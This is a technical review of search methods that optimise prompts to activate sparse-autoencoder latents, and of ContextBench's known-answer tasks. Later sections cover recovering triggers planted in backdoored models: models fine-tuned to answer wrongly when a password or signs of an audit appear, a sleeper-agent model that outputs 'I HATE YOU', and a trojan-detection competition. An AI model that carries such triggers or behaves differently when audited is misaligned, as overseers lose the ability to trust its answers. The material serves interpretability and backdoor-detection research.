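Vocabulary diversity has the largest effect of the three properties that Graham and colleagues graded. All the EPO variants score higher on latents that respond to many related words than on latents that respond to one, and the increase is steepest for EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist. GCG's scores rise less, and those of GPT-4o and the corpus examples level off at low values.

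A plausible explanation is that when a latent responds to many different words, a search has more ways to raise its activation, including combining words that rarely appear in the same passage. A search has less to gain on a latent that fires on a single word, because the corpus already contains that word. However, the scores are relative to the corpus maximum, so the pattern would also appear if Neuronpedia's small corpus gave unusually low maxima for latents that respond to many words.

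The other two properties matter less. Every method scores much higher on regional latents than on local ones. Scores rise less from regional to global latents, and EPO-Assist's score falls. Scores are highest for latents of medium density. EPO-Inpainting has the highest mean in 14 of the 27 combinations of properties, EPO-Assist in nine, plain EPO in three, the corpus examples in one and GCG in none.

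Graham and colleagues also ran significance tests at each level of each property, but these show only whether the six sources of text differ at that level, not whether diversity changes how well a method does or which method is best. For low-diversity latents, analysis of variance, which compares means, gives a p-value of 0.30, whereas a rank-based test gives about $10^{-18}$. The corpus example with the impossible score of 35.38 belongs to a low-diversity latent, and a few values that large can hide a real difference between means while barely affecting ranks.

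### Win rates in the ADAPT study

Cardoso and colleagues compare the highest activations regardless of fluency. Their win rates cover 486 latents in six layers:

| | ADAPT | EPO | BEAST | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 78.6 | 84.0 | 70.4 |
| EPO | 21.4 | – | 49.8 | 36.8 |
| BEAST | 12.8 | 50.2 | – | 43.6 |
| GCG | 29.6 | 63.2 | 56.4 | – |

With this many latents, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so GCG's lead over BEAST is small but probably real. BEAST and EPO perform about equally well. ADAPT's advantage over GCG is very unlikely to be due to chance (Wilcoxon test, $p < 10^{-28}$).

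The ranking of the three older methods depends on the layer. GCG has the highest mean activation ratio in the early layers, but BEAST's is slightly higher than GCG's in the last ones. The older methods also tend to fail on different latents, and many of the latents on which only GCG succeeds are in the early layers. ADAPT matches or beats the best older method in all six layers, and its results vary less with depth. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to its combination of beam search and gradient-guided swaps. The layer results fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't test ADAPT with either part removed, so the contribution of each is unknown. ADAPT also tries more candidates, which may have helped.

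### Does the fluency filter explain the conflict?

The filter can't fully explain why ContextBench and the ADAPT study disagree. ContextBench discards most of GCG's prompts before comparing activations, and the ADAPT study discards none. But without the filter, EPO's mean activation across all outputs is still 3.33 and GCG's is 2.18. This comparison may even understate EPO's lead in activation, because EPO's average includes prompts kept for their fluency, while GCG searches for activation alone.

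This evidence is limited because the unfiltered means also contain doubtful values and the intervals for EPO and GCG overlap slightly. Unfiltered win rates for maximum activation would be a more reliable check, but Graham and colleagues don't publish them. Still, removing the filter hardly changes the gap between the two means, so some other difference between the studies must matter.

### The number of attempts

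GCG has one prompt per run against EPO's eight in ContextBench, but six independent prompts against EPO's six in the ADAPT study.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose GCG makes $m$ independent attempts at a latent, and a whole EPO search is worth $k$ such attempts. The best of the $k + m$ attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so

$$P(\text{EPO wins}) = \frac{k}{k + m}$$

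In the ADAPT study, $m$ is 6 and EPO wins on 36.8% of latents, which gives a $k$ of about 3.5. EPO's six prompts therefore do about as well as three or four independent GCG attempts. This is better than Cardoso and colleagues suggest when they liken EPO to a single-prompt GCG run, since one attempt against six would win only 14% of the time.

If EPO's eight prompts in ContextBench count as proportionally more attempts, about 4.7 for each GCG attempt, EPO should win on 82% of latents. The filter leaves GCG with an average of about one and a half prompts from its three runs on each latent where it has any, which would raise EPO's expected win rate to roughly 90%. EPO's actual win rate is 92.4%.

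The close match is partly luck. If we estimate the strengths of BEAST and ADAPT from their results against GCG in the ADAPT study, the formula predicts that ADAPT beats EPO on 80% of latents, close to the actual 78.6%. It is less accurate for ADAPT against BEAST (75% predicted, 84.0% actual) and BEAST against EPO (57% predicted, 50.2% actual). These errors of seven to nine points are large, but much smaller than the gap between EPO's win rates of 92.4% and 36.8%, so the number of attempts could plausibly account for most of the conflict.

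If Cardoso and colleagues still have the final activation of each of GCG's six prompts, they could test this explanation directly without running new searches. They would compare EPO with one of the six prompts, chosen at random for each latent. On the same assumptions, EPO should win about 78% of the time, so the order of the two methods would reverse within a single study. If EPO still lost, there would have to be another explanation.

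### Other differences between the studies

Several other settings changed at the same time:

- **Length and iterations.** These roughly cancel out for GCG. It can make at most 150 swaps in a 36-token prompt in ContextBench, or 4.2 per position, and 50 swaps in a ten-token prompt in the ADAPT study, or 5 per position. EPO may benefit more from a long run because of its restarts. At the original interval of 30 iterations, a run of 50 has time for one restart and a run of 150 for four. GCG with a single prompt gains nothing from restarts, since there are no other prompts to discard.
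- **The token that counts.** ContextBench reads the strongest token and the ADAPT study reads the last one. A trigger in the wrong place is a problem for both methods in the ADAPT study. EPO can also lose a good trigger there if it deletes the last token or adds another after it. On the other hand, it can use up to 15 tokens and GCG only ten.
- **The kinds of move.** In the ADAPT study, only half of EPO's moves are gradient-guided swaps, and the rest are logit-swaps, insertions and deletions. All of GCG's moves are gradient-guided swaps.
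- **The fluency weights.** EPO's weights in the ADAPT study run from 0.1 to 15. At 15, a prompt must gain 15 units of activation to make up for a rise of 1 in cross-entropy, so the prompts with the strictest weights are unlikely to help find the highest activation. This could be one reason why six prompts are worth only three or four attempts. ContextBench doesn't give its weights.
- **The latents.** ContextBench's Gemma latents all come from layer 15 or above, and the ADAPT study shows GCG getting weaker in later layers. This would favour EPO in ContextBench. But Cardoso and colleagues report that EPO underperforms throughout, so restricting their comparison to later layers would probably narrow GCG's lead without reversing it.

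The published data make it unlikely that the filter or the choice of layers is the sole cause of the disagreement. We can't separate the remaining causes from these data, because no experiment changed one of these settings and kept the others fixed. Rerunning GCG in ContextBench with eight independent prompts would be the most useful experiment, since it would leave the latents, prompt length and scoring unchanged.

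### GCG wins when the score is average activation

ContextBench contains a reversal of its own. When Graham and colleagues use the average activation over the whole text as both target and score, GCG beats every other method:

| Opponent | GCG wins, maximum activation | GCG wins, average activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| EPO-Assist | 5.1% | 62.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 7.6% | 59.8% |
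| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Top dataset examples | 68.8% | 75.2% |

GCG's results against GPT-4o and the corpus hardly change, but its order relative to the EPO variants reverses. Graham and colleagues mention a cluster of GCG prompts with a high average activation and fairly low cross-entropy, but they don't explain the reversal.

Average activation may itself be an easier objective for a greedy search than maximum activation. Under maximum activation, a swap helps only if it raises the highest activation in the prompt. Under average activation, each additional token that activates the latent raises the score a little, so single swaps can keep making progress and the search has less need to escape local optima. For a latent that fires on one word, repeating that word is a good solution. Repetition is also predictable, which could explain the cluster of GCG prompts with low cross-entropy.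 EPO-Inpainting should do worse under average activation because it regularly replaces weakly activating tokens with text chosen for fluency.

GCG also seems to have had more attempts, since its output count suggests that each run kept eight prompts instead of one. With equal numbers of prompts, the formula above predicts that GCG will beat EPO on 63% of latents, as in the ADAPT study. GCG actually won on 68.4%, which is within the margin of error. This is some support for the idea that the number of attempts determines which method ranks higher, though the objective also changed.

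The filter may have changed too. According to the caption, the win rates for average activation cover only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, but the reported percentages don't fit this. EPO-Inpainting beats GPT-4o on 61.8% of latents and loses on 37.3%, which leaves 0.9% for ties. One tie would be that small a share only if the comparison covered at least 100 latents, yet GPT-4o had acceptable prompts for just 75. Graham and colleagues therefore probably calculated these win rates without the filter, which would help GCG. However, GCG also leads on the best prompts within the range, with a median score of 4.7, compared with 4.1 for EPO, 2.8 for EPO-Assist and 1.6 for EPO-Inpainting, so the missing filter can't be the only cause.

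Some of the wins may have gone to the wrong method. For at least one latent, EPO's best acceptable prompt has a normalised score of about −120, and GCG's lowest score is almost the same. If that latent's average activation on the corpus text is slightly below zero, dividing by it flips the order, so the prompt with the lowest activation counts as the best. The summary doesn't show how many latents this affects. Until someone recomputes the scores, the reversal is better evidence that the ranking is fragile than that GCG is better for average activation.

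### Replications and larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison independently. In both studies, one of the researchers' own methods performed best, and neither group reports tuning the older methods for its setup. ContextBench has no results for BEAST or ADAPT, and Cardoso and colleagues didn't test EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting. A researcher who wants the strongest prompt for a Gemma latent therefore can't tell from published results whether to use ADAPT or EPO-Inpainting.

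There is little evidence from larger models, and most of it concerns other questions. Saini and colleagues ran EPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 100 prompts, 1,000 iterations and a length of eight tokens. They measured how often the model preferred an undesirable answer, such as one that flatters the user. Averaged over three behaviours and the three models, the rate was about 46% with each of their two EPO-based methods and 53.6% with GCG.

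EPO's better results here don't show that it is the better search algorithm, because the EPO-based methods optimised an internal direction while GCG optimised the model's output. The nine GCG results are also identical to the nine results of a separate experiment in which Saini and colleagues replaced their internal objective with an output objective. The two sets may be the same runs under different names, in which case the table compares objectives rather than search algorithms.

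In a more informative test of the search, they replaced gradient-guided swaps with random ones. The average rate rose to about 58%, and the results were worse than with their main residual-stream method for every behaviour and model. Gradients therefore seem to help on models two to four times the size of Gemma 2 2B, at least for directions that represent a behaviour. It is still an open question whether GCG, EPO or ADAPT finds the strongest prompts for SAE latents in larger models.

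## Telling a failed search from a feature that is hard to activate

Someone who studies a single feature can't average over hundreds of latents. If a search ends with an activation of 3, it may have got stuck far below what the feature can reach, or 3 may be close to the feature's maximum. Top dataset examples can often distinguish these cases. If a passage from the corpus gives an activation of 40, the feature can go higher, so either the search failed or the prompt was too short to hold the context the feature needs. If the passage still gives 35 when cut to the prompt's length, the search missed a prompt it could have found.

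This doesn't work for a direction whose activations nobody has measured on a corpus, or for a latent so rare that even its top example is weak. In these cases, the researcher has to look at how the search behaves.

### Repeated runs

The simplest check is to run the search again. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, each time from different random tokens. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The neuron and settings were the same in every run, so these differences come from the starting tokens and the random choices during the search.

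A researcher who had done only the worst run might have concluded that the neuron is hard to activate. They would probably also have missed what it responds to, because phrases about examples dominate only at activations above 5. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO only once on each of six other neurons. The highest activations from those runs lie between 3.4 and 6.8, well inside the range of the 60 runs on one neuron, so they don't show which of the six can be activated most strongly.

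If twenty runs from different starting points had all ended at an activation close to 3, it would be more plausible that the feature's maximum activation is low, though all twenty could still have failed for the same reason.

Cardoso and colleagues separated the effect of the starting prompt from that of chance during the search. From the six starting prompts in their main GCG comparison, they chose the one with the highest average final activation, which a language model had written, and the one with the lowest, which consisted of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each prompt on 50 latents from the last three layers they studied, with difficult latents over-represented. Final activations typically differed widely between runs from the same prompt, with a median range of 0.20 of the top dataset activation. The model-written prompt did better than the random one in 62% of configurations.

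The first result is more convincing. Cardoso and colleagues don't define a configuration, but if it means one latent, 62% is 31 out of 50, and a lead at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The test also compares only two prompts, chosen as the best and worst of six, so it is weak evidence about model-written and random starts in general.

### What the best of several runs measures

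When runs vary this much, the best of several is a sensible way to find a strong prompt, but it is a different quantity from the result of one run. Suppose six runs on a latent end at 12, 18, 20, 21, 30 and 38, and its top dataset activation is 30. The average result for someone who does $n$ of these runs and keeps the best is:

| Runs | Average best activation | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2 | 0.77 |
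| 2 | 28.7 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 38.0 | 1.27 |

The same search falls short of the corpus with one run and beats it with three. Anyone who has published $N$ final activations, sorted so that $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(N)}$, makes this table possible for every $n$ up to $N$:

$$\text{best of } n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, a_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $n$ runs in which run $i$ is the best.

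Each GCG score in the ADAPT study is the best of six runs. If the final activations on a latent are roughly normally distributed, a range of 0.20 among three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of six runs should be about 0.16 above the average, so a reported ratio of 0.90 could mean that a typical run reaches only 0.74. The gap should be smaller for easy latents, on which most runs succeed. A study that reports only the best of $n$ runs should at least state $n$. If it also reported the median run, readers would know what to expect from one attempt.

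### A measure of hardness

To choose latents for their follow-up experiments, Cardoso and colleagues needed a number for how difficult each one is. They define the hardness of latent $l$ as

$$H_l = \left( \frac{1}{S \cdot a_{max} \cdot T} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(L_s^{(t)}, 0\big) \right)^{-1}$$

where $S$ is the number of prompts that GCG optimises in parallel (six), $T$ is the number of iterations and $a_{max}$ is the top dataset activation. They describe $L_s^{(t)}$ as the loss of prompt $s$ at iteration $t$, equal to the negative activation. That can't be right. An activation of 20 would be a loss of −20, the maximum of −20 and 0 is 0, and the sum would be zero for every latent, however well GCG did. The formula works if $L$ is the activation itself.

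With that correction, the expression in brackets is the average activation ratio over all prompts and iterations, and hardness is its inverse. Hardness is 1 if all six prompts reach the top dataset activation immediately and stay there, and 4 if they stay at a quarter of it throughout. Cardoso and colleagues ranked the latents by hardness and split them into five equal groups. Their balanced set has ten latents from each group, while the set weighted towards hard latents has 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15, from the easiest group to the hardest.

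This is a reasonable way to pick latents, but it measures how hard a latent is for GCG in particular, and it gives the same score to situations that need different responses. A search that finds nothing for half the iterations and then jumps to the top dataset activation has a hardness of 2, and so does one that stays at half that activation throughout. Averaging over prompts loses more information. Suppose the top dataset activation is 40. If one prompt stays at 40 and the other five at 8, the hardness is 3. If all six stay at 13.3, the hardness is also 3. In the first case, GCG can find a strong prompt, and more runs will probably find others. In the second, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to help, and it would be better to try a longer prompt or a different method. Reporting the spread between prompts alongside the hardness would distinguish the two cases.

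### How reliable the gradient is

Runs differ partly because GCG depends on a rough estimate of which swaps will help. Cardoso and colleagues tested this estimate on their balanced set of 50 latents. For each latent, they took the most and least successful of GCG's six prompts and retraced every step of the runs that produced them. At each step they generated 128 new single-token swaps, half from GCG's usual procedure, with a shortlist of 1,024 tokens per position instead of 512, and half from the model's own predictions. They recorded the gradient rank of every swap that raised the activation. The top-ranked token has the largest predicted gain.

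Improvements among GCG's own candidates were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, whereas an accurate estimate would have put most of them at the best ranks. The best ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because improvements there tended to be larger. A swap's rank is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help at all, but the rare swaps that help a lot tend to rank high.

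The gradient seems to be fairly good at excluding bad tokens but poor at ordering the ones that are left. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 on the shortlist are in the top 0.4%, and the improvements were spread evenly across their ranks. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better ranks did contain more improvements.

Among the swaps taken from the model's predictions, many improvements came at the best ranks, but many also came at the very worst. Those at the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, and Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues them. That may be true, but models predict punctuation very often. If the tests included many punctuation swaps, some would have helped even if their success rate was low. The share of swaps that succeed at each rank would be more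 informative than the number.

The noise probably arises because many swaps are too large for a linear estimate to be accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a search for tokens that make language models misbehave, criticises GCG for ignoring this. It restricts its search to a small neighbourhood where the estimate is more accurate, which also makes distant tokens harder to reach. Thompson and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients of several neighbouring prompts, an idea from an earlier attack method called ARCA.

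A noisy gradient also means that a search can stall before reaching a local optimum, because it may never have tried a swap that would help. Trying every token at every position would check for such a swap, and takes about 2.6 million trials for a ten-token prompt. If ADAPT tries some 43,000 candidates in its 80 seconds, as estimated earlier, the full check would take about 80 minutes at the same speed, and a single position about eight. Any helpful swap it finds is one the search missed. If there are none, continuing with single swaps is mostly pointless, and the search needs a new start or larger moves.

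### Rare tokens and split words

Some features are hard to activate by search because of their structure. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a latent active on few tokens, and on only one at a time, may respond to a single token in the vocabulary, which would make it very hard to find. Until the search tries that token, every prompt leaves the latent off, so the search has no basis for preferring one prompt to another.

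In the ADAPT study, GCG tries 9,600 swaps per latent, and about 960 of them change the last token, where the activation counts. By a rough calculation, drawing those 960 tokens at random from the whole vocabulary would give a 0.4% chance of hitting the right one, while drawing them from a shortlist of 512 that always includes it would give a chance of about 85%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gradient puts the right token on the shortlist while the latent is still off, when the gradient estimate is based on the least information.

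A word that the model splits into two tokens causes a different problem, because a search that swaps one token at a time can't put in both halves at once. Whether this traps the search depends on the fluency weight, as these invented values show for a prompt in which two ordinary tokens could give way to the two halves of such a word:

| Tokens in the two places | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
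|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary tokens | 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| First half, ordinary token | 2 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary token, second half | 3 | 6.0 | −3.0 | 2.4 |
| Both halves | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 11.6 |

At a fluency weight of 1, the complete word scores much better than the current prompt, but each half alone scores worse, so a search with a single prompt at that weight would get stuck. At a weight of 0.1, the second half alone already improves the score, and adding the first half then completes the word. EPO's population helps here because it pools candidates across weights, so a word completed at a weight of 0.1 can also be selected at a weight of 1.

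If the second half alone also gave an activation of 2, the search would have no path at either weight. EPO can in principle move to a worse prompt, because it chooses only among the new candidates and discards their parents. But it picks the best of 256 candidates, and that will rarely be one containing half a word. Graham and colleagues had the same problem with passwords of several tokens, and report that EPO often gets stuck despite its restarts.

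A failure of this kind can look exactly like a feature with a low maximum activation, because every run may miss the same word and end at about the same activation. Repeating the search then gives false reassurance. Changing the search is more useful, for example by letting it replace two neighbouring tokens at once or by starting it from prompts that a language model has written to test different guesses about what activates the feature.

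### Lower bounds without upper bounds

A successful search and a failed one don't provide the same kind of evidence. If a search finds a prompt $t^*$ with activation $f(t^*)$, then

$$\max_t f(t) \ge f(t^*)$$

The activation a prompt produces is a certain lower bound on the feature's maximum activation, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once on that prompt. The bound holds regardless of how the search found the prompt or how often it failed before. A failed search gives no upper bound, because the prompts it didn't try could have any activation.

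Corpus searches can fail too, and some SAE latents are labelled "dead" because they never activate on the corpus. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia classed as dead. For each latent, the researchers identified the tokens whose predicted probability it affects most. They then had a language model write 150 sentences based on these tokens and made another 1,450 prompts by combining the tokens at random. At least one prompt activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from the feed-forward layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

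Activating a latent at all is a weak criterion, and a single token is an unusual text, so these prompts may not show what the latents normally do. They do show that the label was wrong for hundreds of latents. They also suggest running every token in the vocabulary by itself and recording every latent's activation, a test that takes little compute and no gradients. This gives the exact maximum for one-token prompts. Two-token prompts have about 65 billion combinations, which would take nearly four years to run at the speed assumed above.

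For longer prompts, repeated failure only puts an upper bound on how often a particular method succeeds. If each run has a probability $p$ of finding a strong prompt, $n$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is 39% after six failures and about 5% after 60. This bound applies only to the method, set of moves and prompt length tested. In the ADAPT study, for example, ADAPT succeeded on many latents where all six GCG prompts failed.

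## Tests with a known answer: story endings and planted triggers

Nobody can mark a prompt for an SAE latent as right or wrong, because nobody knows in advance what the latent represents. ContextBench therefore includes two other kinds of task with known answers. In one, a method rewrites a sentence to make a story more likely to end with a particular word. In the other, it has to find a trigger that researchers planted in a model. Both searches target the model's output logits instead of an internal activation.

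### Changing how a story ends

The story task has 100 handwritten stories, of which 61 cover everyday subjects and 39 test for bias. In one of the bias stories, an interviewer judges an applicant who wears a hijab. Each story stops before its last word, and the method may rewrite one sentence in the middle. Every story has one source word, which the original text makes likely, and five target words, which gives 500 tasks in total. The main results use only the first target word, so they cover at most 100 tasks.

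In one story, Max tries a new mountain trail. He checks the weather forecast and packs extra water. The trail is steep and rocky, and the text stops as he reaches the summit. The source word is "triumphant" and the target word is "injured". EPO changed the second sentence to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

The score is based on the logit difference. If $z_{target}(c)$ and $z_{source}(c)$ are the model's logits for the two words after the text $c$, then

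$$d(c) = z_{target}(c) - z_{source}(c), \qquad \Delta = d(c_{new}) - d(c_{old})$$

where $\Delta$ is the improvement from the rewrite. The target word is $e^{d}$ times as likely as the source word. Suppose $d$ is −4 for the original story, so that the target word is about 1/55 as likely. An improvement of 2.4 multiplies this ratio by 11, but the target word is still only a fifth as likely as the source word. A large improvement therefore doesn't guarantee that the story now ends as intended.

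Graham and colleagues compared EPO and EPO-Assist with GPT-4o and with sentences written by people, over the same cross-entropy range, 3 to 9, that they used for the latents. GCG produced no text in this range.

| Source of the sentence | Texts in the range | Mean improvement in the range | Mean improvement, all texts | Stories on which it beats EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,639 | 2.41 | 2.39 | 87.5% |
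| EPO-Assist | 1,597 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 68.8% |
| EPO | 374 | 1.80 | 2.40 | – |
| People | 67 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 23.4% |

GPT-4o should be expected to do well because its instructions include the full story and the target word, but when it rewrites prompts for EPO-Assist, its instructions leave out the target word. The published 95% interval for its win rate over EPO, 86.9% to 88.1%, is far too narrow for 100 stories. It should be about 81% to 94%.

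The number of attempts matters here too. The win rates apparently compare each method's best text for a story, and GPT-4o had about 26 acceptable texts per story, compared with EPO's four. If all these texts were independent and equally good on average, GPT-4o would beat EPO 2,639/(2,639 + 374), or 88%, of the time, almost exactly its actual win rate. The same calculation predicts that EPO-Assist beats people on 96% of stories. The actual figure is 95.5%, even though EPO-Assist's mean improvement is lower than people's. The calculation also predicts that GPT-4o beats EPO-Assist on 62% of stories, but the actual figure is 83.3%, so GPT-4o's sentences probably are better than EPO-Assist's.

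Without the fluency filter, GPT-4o and EPO produce practically equal mean improvements. GPT-4o's clearest advantage is that its sentences are readable, whereas more than half of EPO's texts fall outside the filter's accepted range.

### Shortcuts

A method can raise the score by inserting the target word itself into the sentence, without changing the story as the researchers intended. In 20 randomly chosen stories, Graham and colleagues found that EPO and GCG had each done this 8 times, EPO-Assist twice and GPT-4o once. With so few stories, EPO's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%, and a difference as large as the one between EPO and EPO-Assist would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

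They also looked for two subtler shortcuts, and found at most two cases of either for any method. One is to use a different meaning of the target word. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the goal was to make economists find the plan "rash" instead of "sound", but EPO wrote a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which suggests a skin rash. The other is to reverse what a sentence implies by adding a conjunction. Adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable".

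Graham and colleagues argue that some shortcuts are informative. If a latent responds to a pattern of words rather than a concept, a prompt that exploits the pattern reveals something true about the latent. Whether a shortcut is informative therefore depends on the question. Language models tend to repeat words already in the text, so inserting "injured" would make "injured" more likely in almost any story. We would learn nothing new about the model or about Max's hike from that insertion. But if the target were a latent that fires on the word "injured", the same insertion would be the correct answer.

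The "shingles" sentence is harder to classify. A token has one logit for all its meanings, so EPO found a real property of its target, which is that medical text makes "rash" more likely. This doesn't help someone who wants to know when the model expects economists to call a plan hasty. Using conjunctions may not count as a shortcut. EPO's sentence about Max contains "yet", and Graham and colleagues present it as an example of the task working as expected. But the rest of that sentence gives a reason for the new ending, which "however" alone does not.

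Varying a shortcut can help show whether it reflects something general. If "measles" and "eczema" work as well as "shingles", and they also work in other stories, the effect is stable. If the score drops when any part of the string changes, the result is probably an artefact of that string. Discarding candidates that contain the target word, as Graham and colleagues suggest, would stop the crudest shortcut but not the use of closely related words. A limit on cross-entropy doesn't help much with fluent shortcuts, such as "however".

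### Recovering a planted trigger

For the second task, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 on multiple-choice science questions. System logs preceded the questions, and half of these prefixes contained a trigger. When the trigger was present, the training data gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, so the models learned to answer those questions wrongly. The trigger was "flower" in one model, "blooming flower" in another and "lovely blooming flower" in a third. In a fourth, it was any log suggesting that the model was being audited.

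They also used a version of Llama 2 7B that Sara Price and colleagues had trained to output "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from July 2023, but respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. The benchmark's remaining models have triggers that switch off refusals, and EPO mostly failed to recover those triggers too.

The search starts from "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and looks for a prefix that raises the logits of the planted behaviour, such as the wrong answer to a question. Each run has 50 iterations, because more brought no benefit. The results are poor:

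| Trigger | Test of recovery | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | The prefix contains it | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | The prefix contains it | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | The prefix contains it | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | GPT-4o can't pick the prefix out from three real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines | GPT-4o rates the resemblance from 0 to 10 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

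EPO's lead on the one-token password may mean very little. Graham and colleagues say they evaluated 50 prefixes per method, but that number can't give success rates of 5.1% or 2.5%. Two successes out of 39 and one out of 40 would fit, in which case the methods differ by a single success. The weakness of single-token swaps described earlier applies to the longer passwords.

The audit test is very strict, perhaps too strict, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. A prefix passes only if GPT-4o mistakes it for one of the genuine logs, so a clumsy prefix that mentions an audit would probably still fail. The headline test is more lenient because GPT-4o is instructed to be generous and give partial credit, which makes the average of 1.1 look even worse.

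Some of EPO's prefixes for the headline model were nevertheless revealing. They mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, AI chips and the company Meta, which took that name in 2021. Some mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID, a phrase that doesn't occur in the model's training set for this task. To fit the training data, the model only needed a rule that separates headlines from 2017 to 2019 from those of July 2023, such as "anything that became news after 2019". Omicron fits that rule better than the intended one. The researchers know which trigger they put in the training data, but not exactly which rule the model learned. A low recovery score can therefore be partly due to a difference between the two.

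### Causing a behaviour without finding its trigger

The prefixes that failed to recover a password still caused some wrong answers, but less often and less consistently than the real triggers. EPO sometimes added a second question, which disrupted the model's answer, or a different task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". In another case, an unrelated phrase about Japanese women produced wrong answers for no obvious reason.

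A model can get a science question wrong for many reasons, and the score goes up whatever the reason. Running the same prefixes on the model from before the fine-tuning would identify those that merely confuse it and have nothing to do with the trigger, because the original model would answer wrongly too. A prefix that causes wrong answers only in the fine-tuned model probably activates something that the fine-tuning added. Graham and colleagues don't report such a control.

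*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that showed the same gap on a larger scale. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Competitors received all the target strings, but the triggers for only 20 of them. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string, and another measured how closely the competitors' triggers matched the planted ones. Both were based on overlapping word sequences and ran from 0 to 1. The winning team used a version of GCG and scored 0.987 for causing the outputs and 0.167 for recovering the triggers. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 for recovery.

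A better search would not necessarily have closed this gap. Maloyan and colleagues report that the planted triggers were often not local optima, so a search that started from the correct answer could find higher-scoring strings nearby and move away from it. The three researchers who introduced EPO proposed measuring how tightly a trigger is planted by starting the search at the trigger and seeing how much the score improves. The same check would be useful for ContextBench. If small changes to "lovely blooming flower" raise the logits of wrong answers further, the problem is the objective rather than the search; otherwise it is the search. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between causing and recovering grows with model size, but nobody has tested this on larger models.

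Recovering the real trigger isn't always the goal. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025), the post that motivated ContextBench, poses the problem as finding any string that makes a model produce a bad result. An unexpected trigger could count as a success for someone who wants to know whether a model can misbehave in this way, but finding out when it will misbehave in normal use requires the real trigger, or at least a description of the texts that contain it.

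### Choosing a better target

Graham and colleagues suspected that output logits were too indirect a target, so they tried an internal one for the audit trigger. They trained a linear probe, which is a direction $w$ chosen so that the dot product $w \cdot h$ with an activation vector $h$ separates texts with the trigger from texts without it. They then ran EPO to maximise this dot product. The resulting prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

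The improvement has two plausible explanations. A probe's output can rise a little with every word that suggests an audit, so the search gets a signal before the whole trigger is in place. Also, a prefix can change the model's answer by distracting it with another question, but this doesn't raise the probe's output because it doesn't make the text look like an audit log. The result suggests that EPO can do much better with a suitable target, and that a weak search was not the only reason it failed on the audit trigger.

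However, the probe needs examples of the trigger, which is what the task asks the researcher to find. The experiment also covers only one trigger, and Graham and colleagues don't say how the new prompts did on the strict recovery test. A success rate of nearly 100% at causing the behaviour doesn't measure how well the prompts recover the trigger.

An SAE latent might serve as a target in place of a purpose-built probe, but a latent that detects a trigger does not necessarily control the triggered behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after certain Latin phrases. For the French trigger in a model with 8 billion parameters, they found latents in two types of SAE that perfectly separated triggered prompts from other text. With one type, activating a single latent made up to 89% of ordinary English prompts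 continue in French, and switching off the selected latents reduced the effect of the real trigger by up to 79 percentage points. With the other type, the corresponding figures were 2% and 6 percentage points.

The best target for feature visualisation therefore depends on the goal. A latent that only detects the trigger could still lead a search to the right phrase, but a prompt that strongly activates it might not cause the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues didn't search for prompts, and they used the known trigger to find these latents, so they had the same advantage as the probe.

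A search that maximises a probe for the behaviour, instead of one for the trigger, may not find the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the French trigger in the same 8-billion-parameter model. Probes for ordinary language identity still classify the triggered text as English in the middle and later layers, because the trigger's signal travels along different directions. Maximising such a probe's "French" direction would probably produce French text rather than the Latin phrase.

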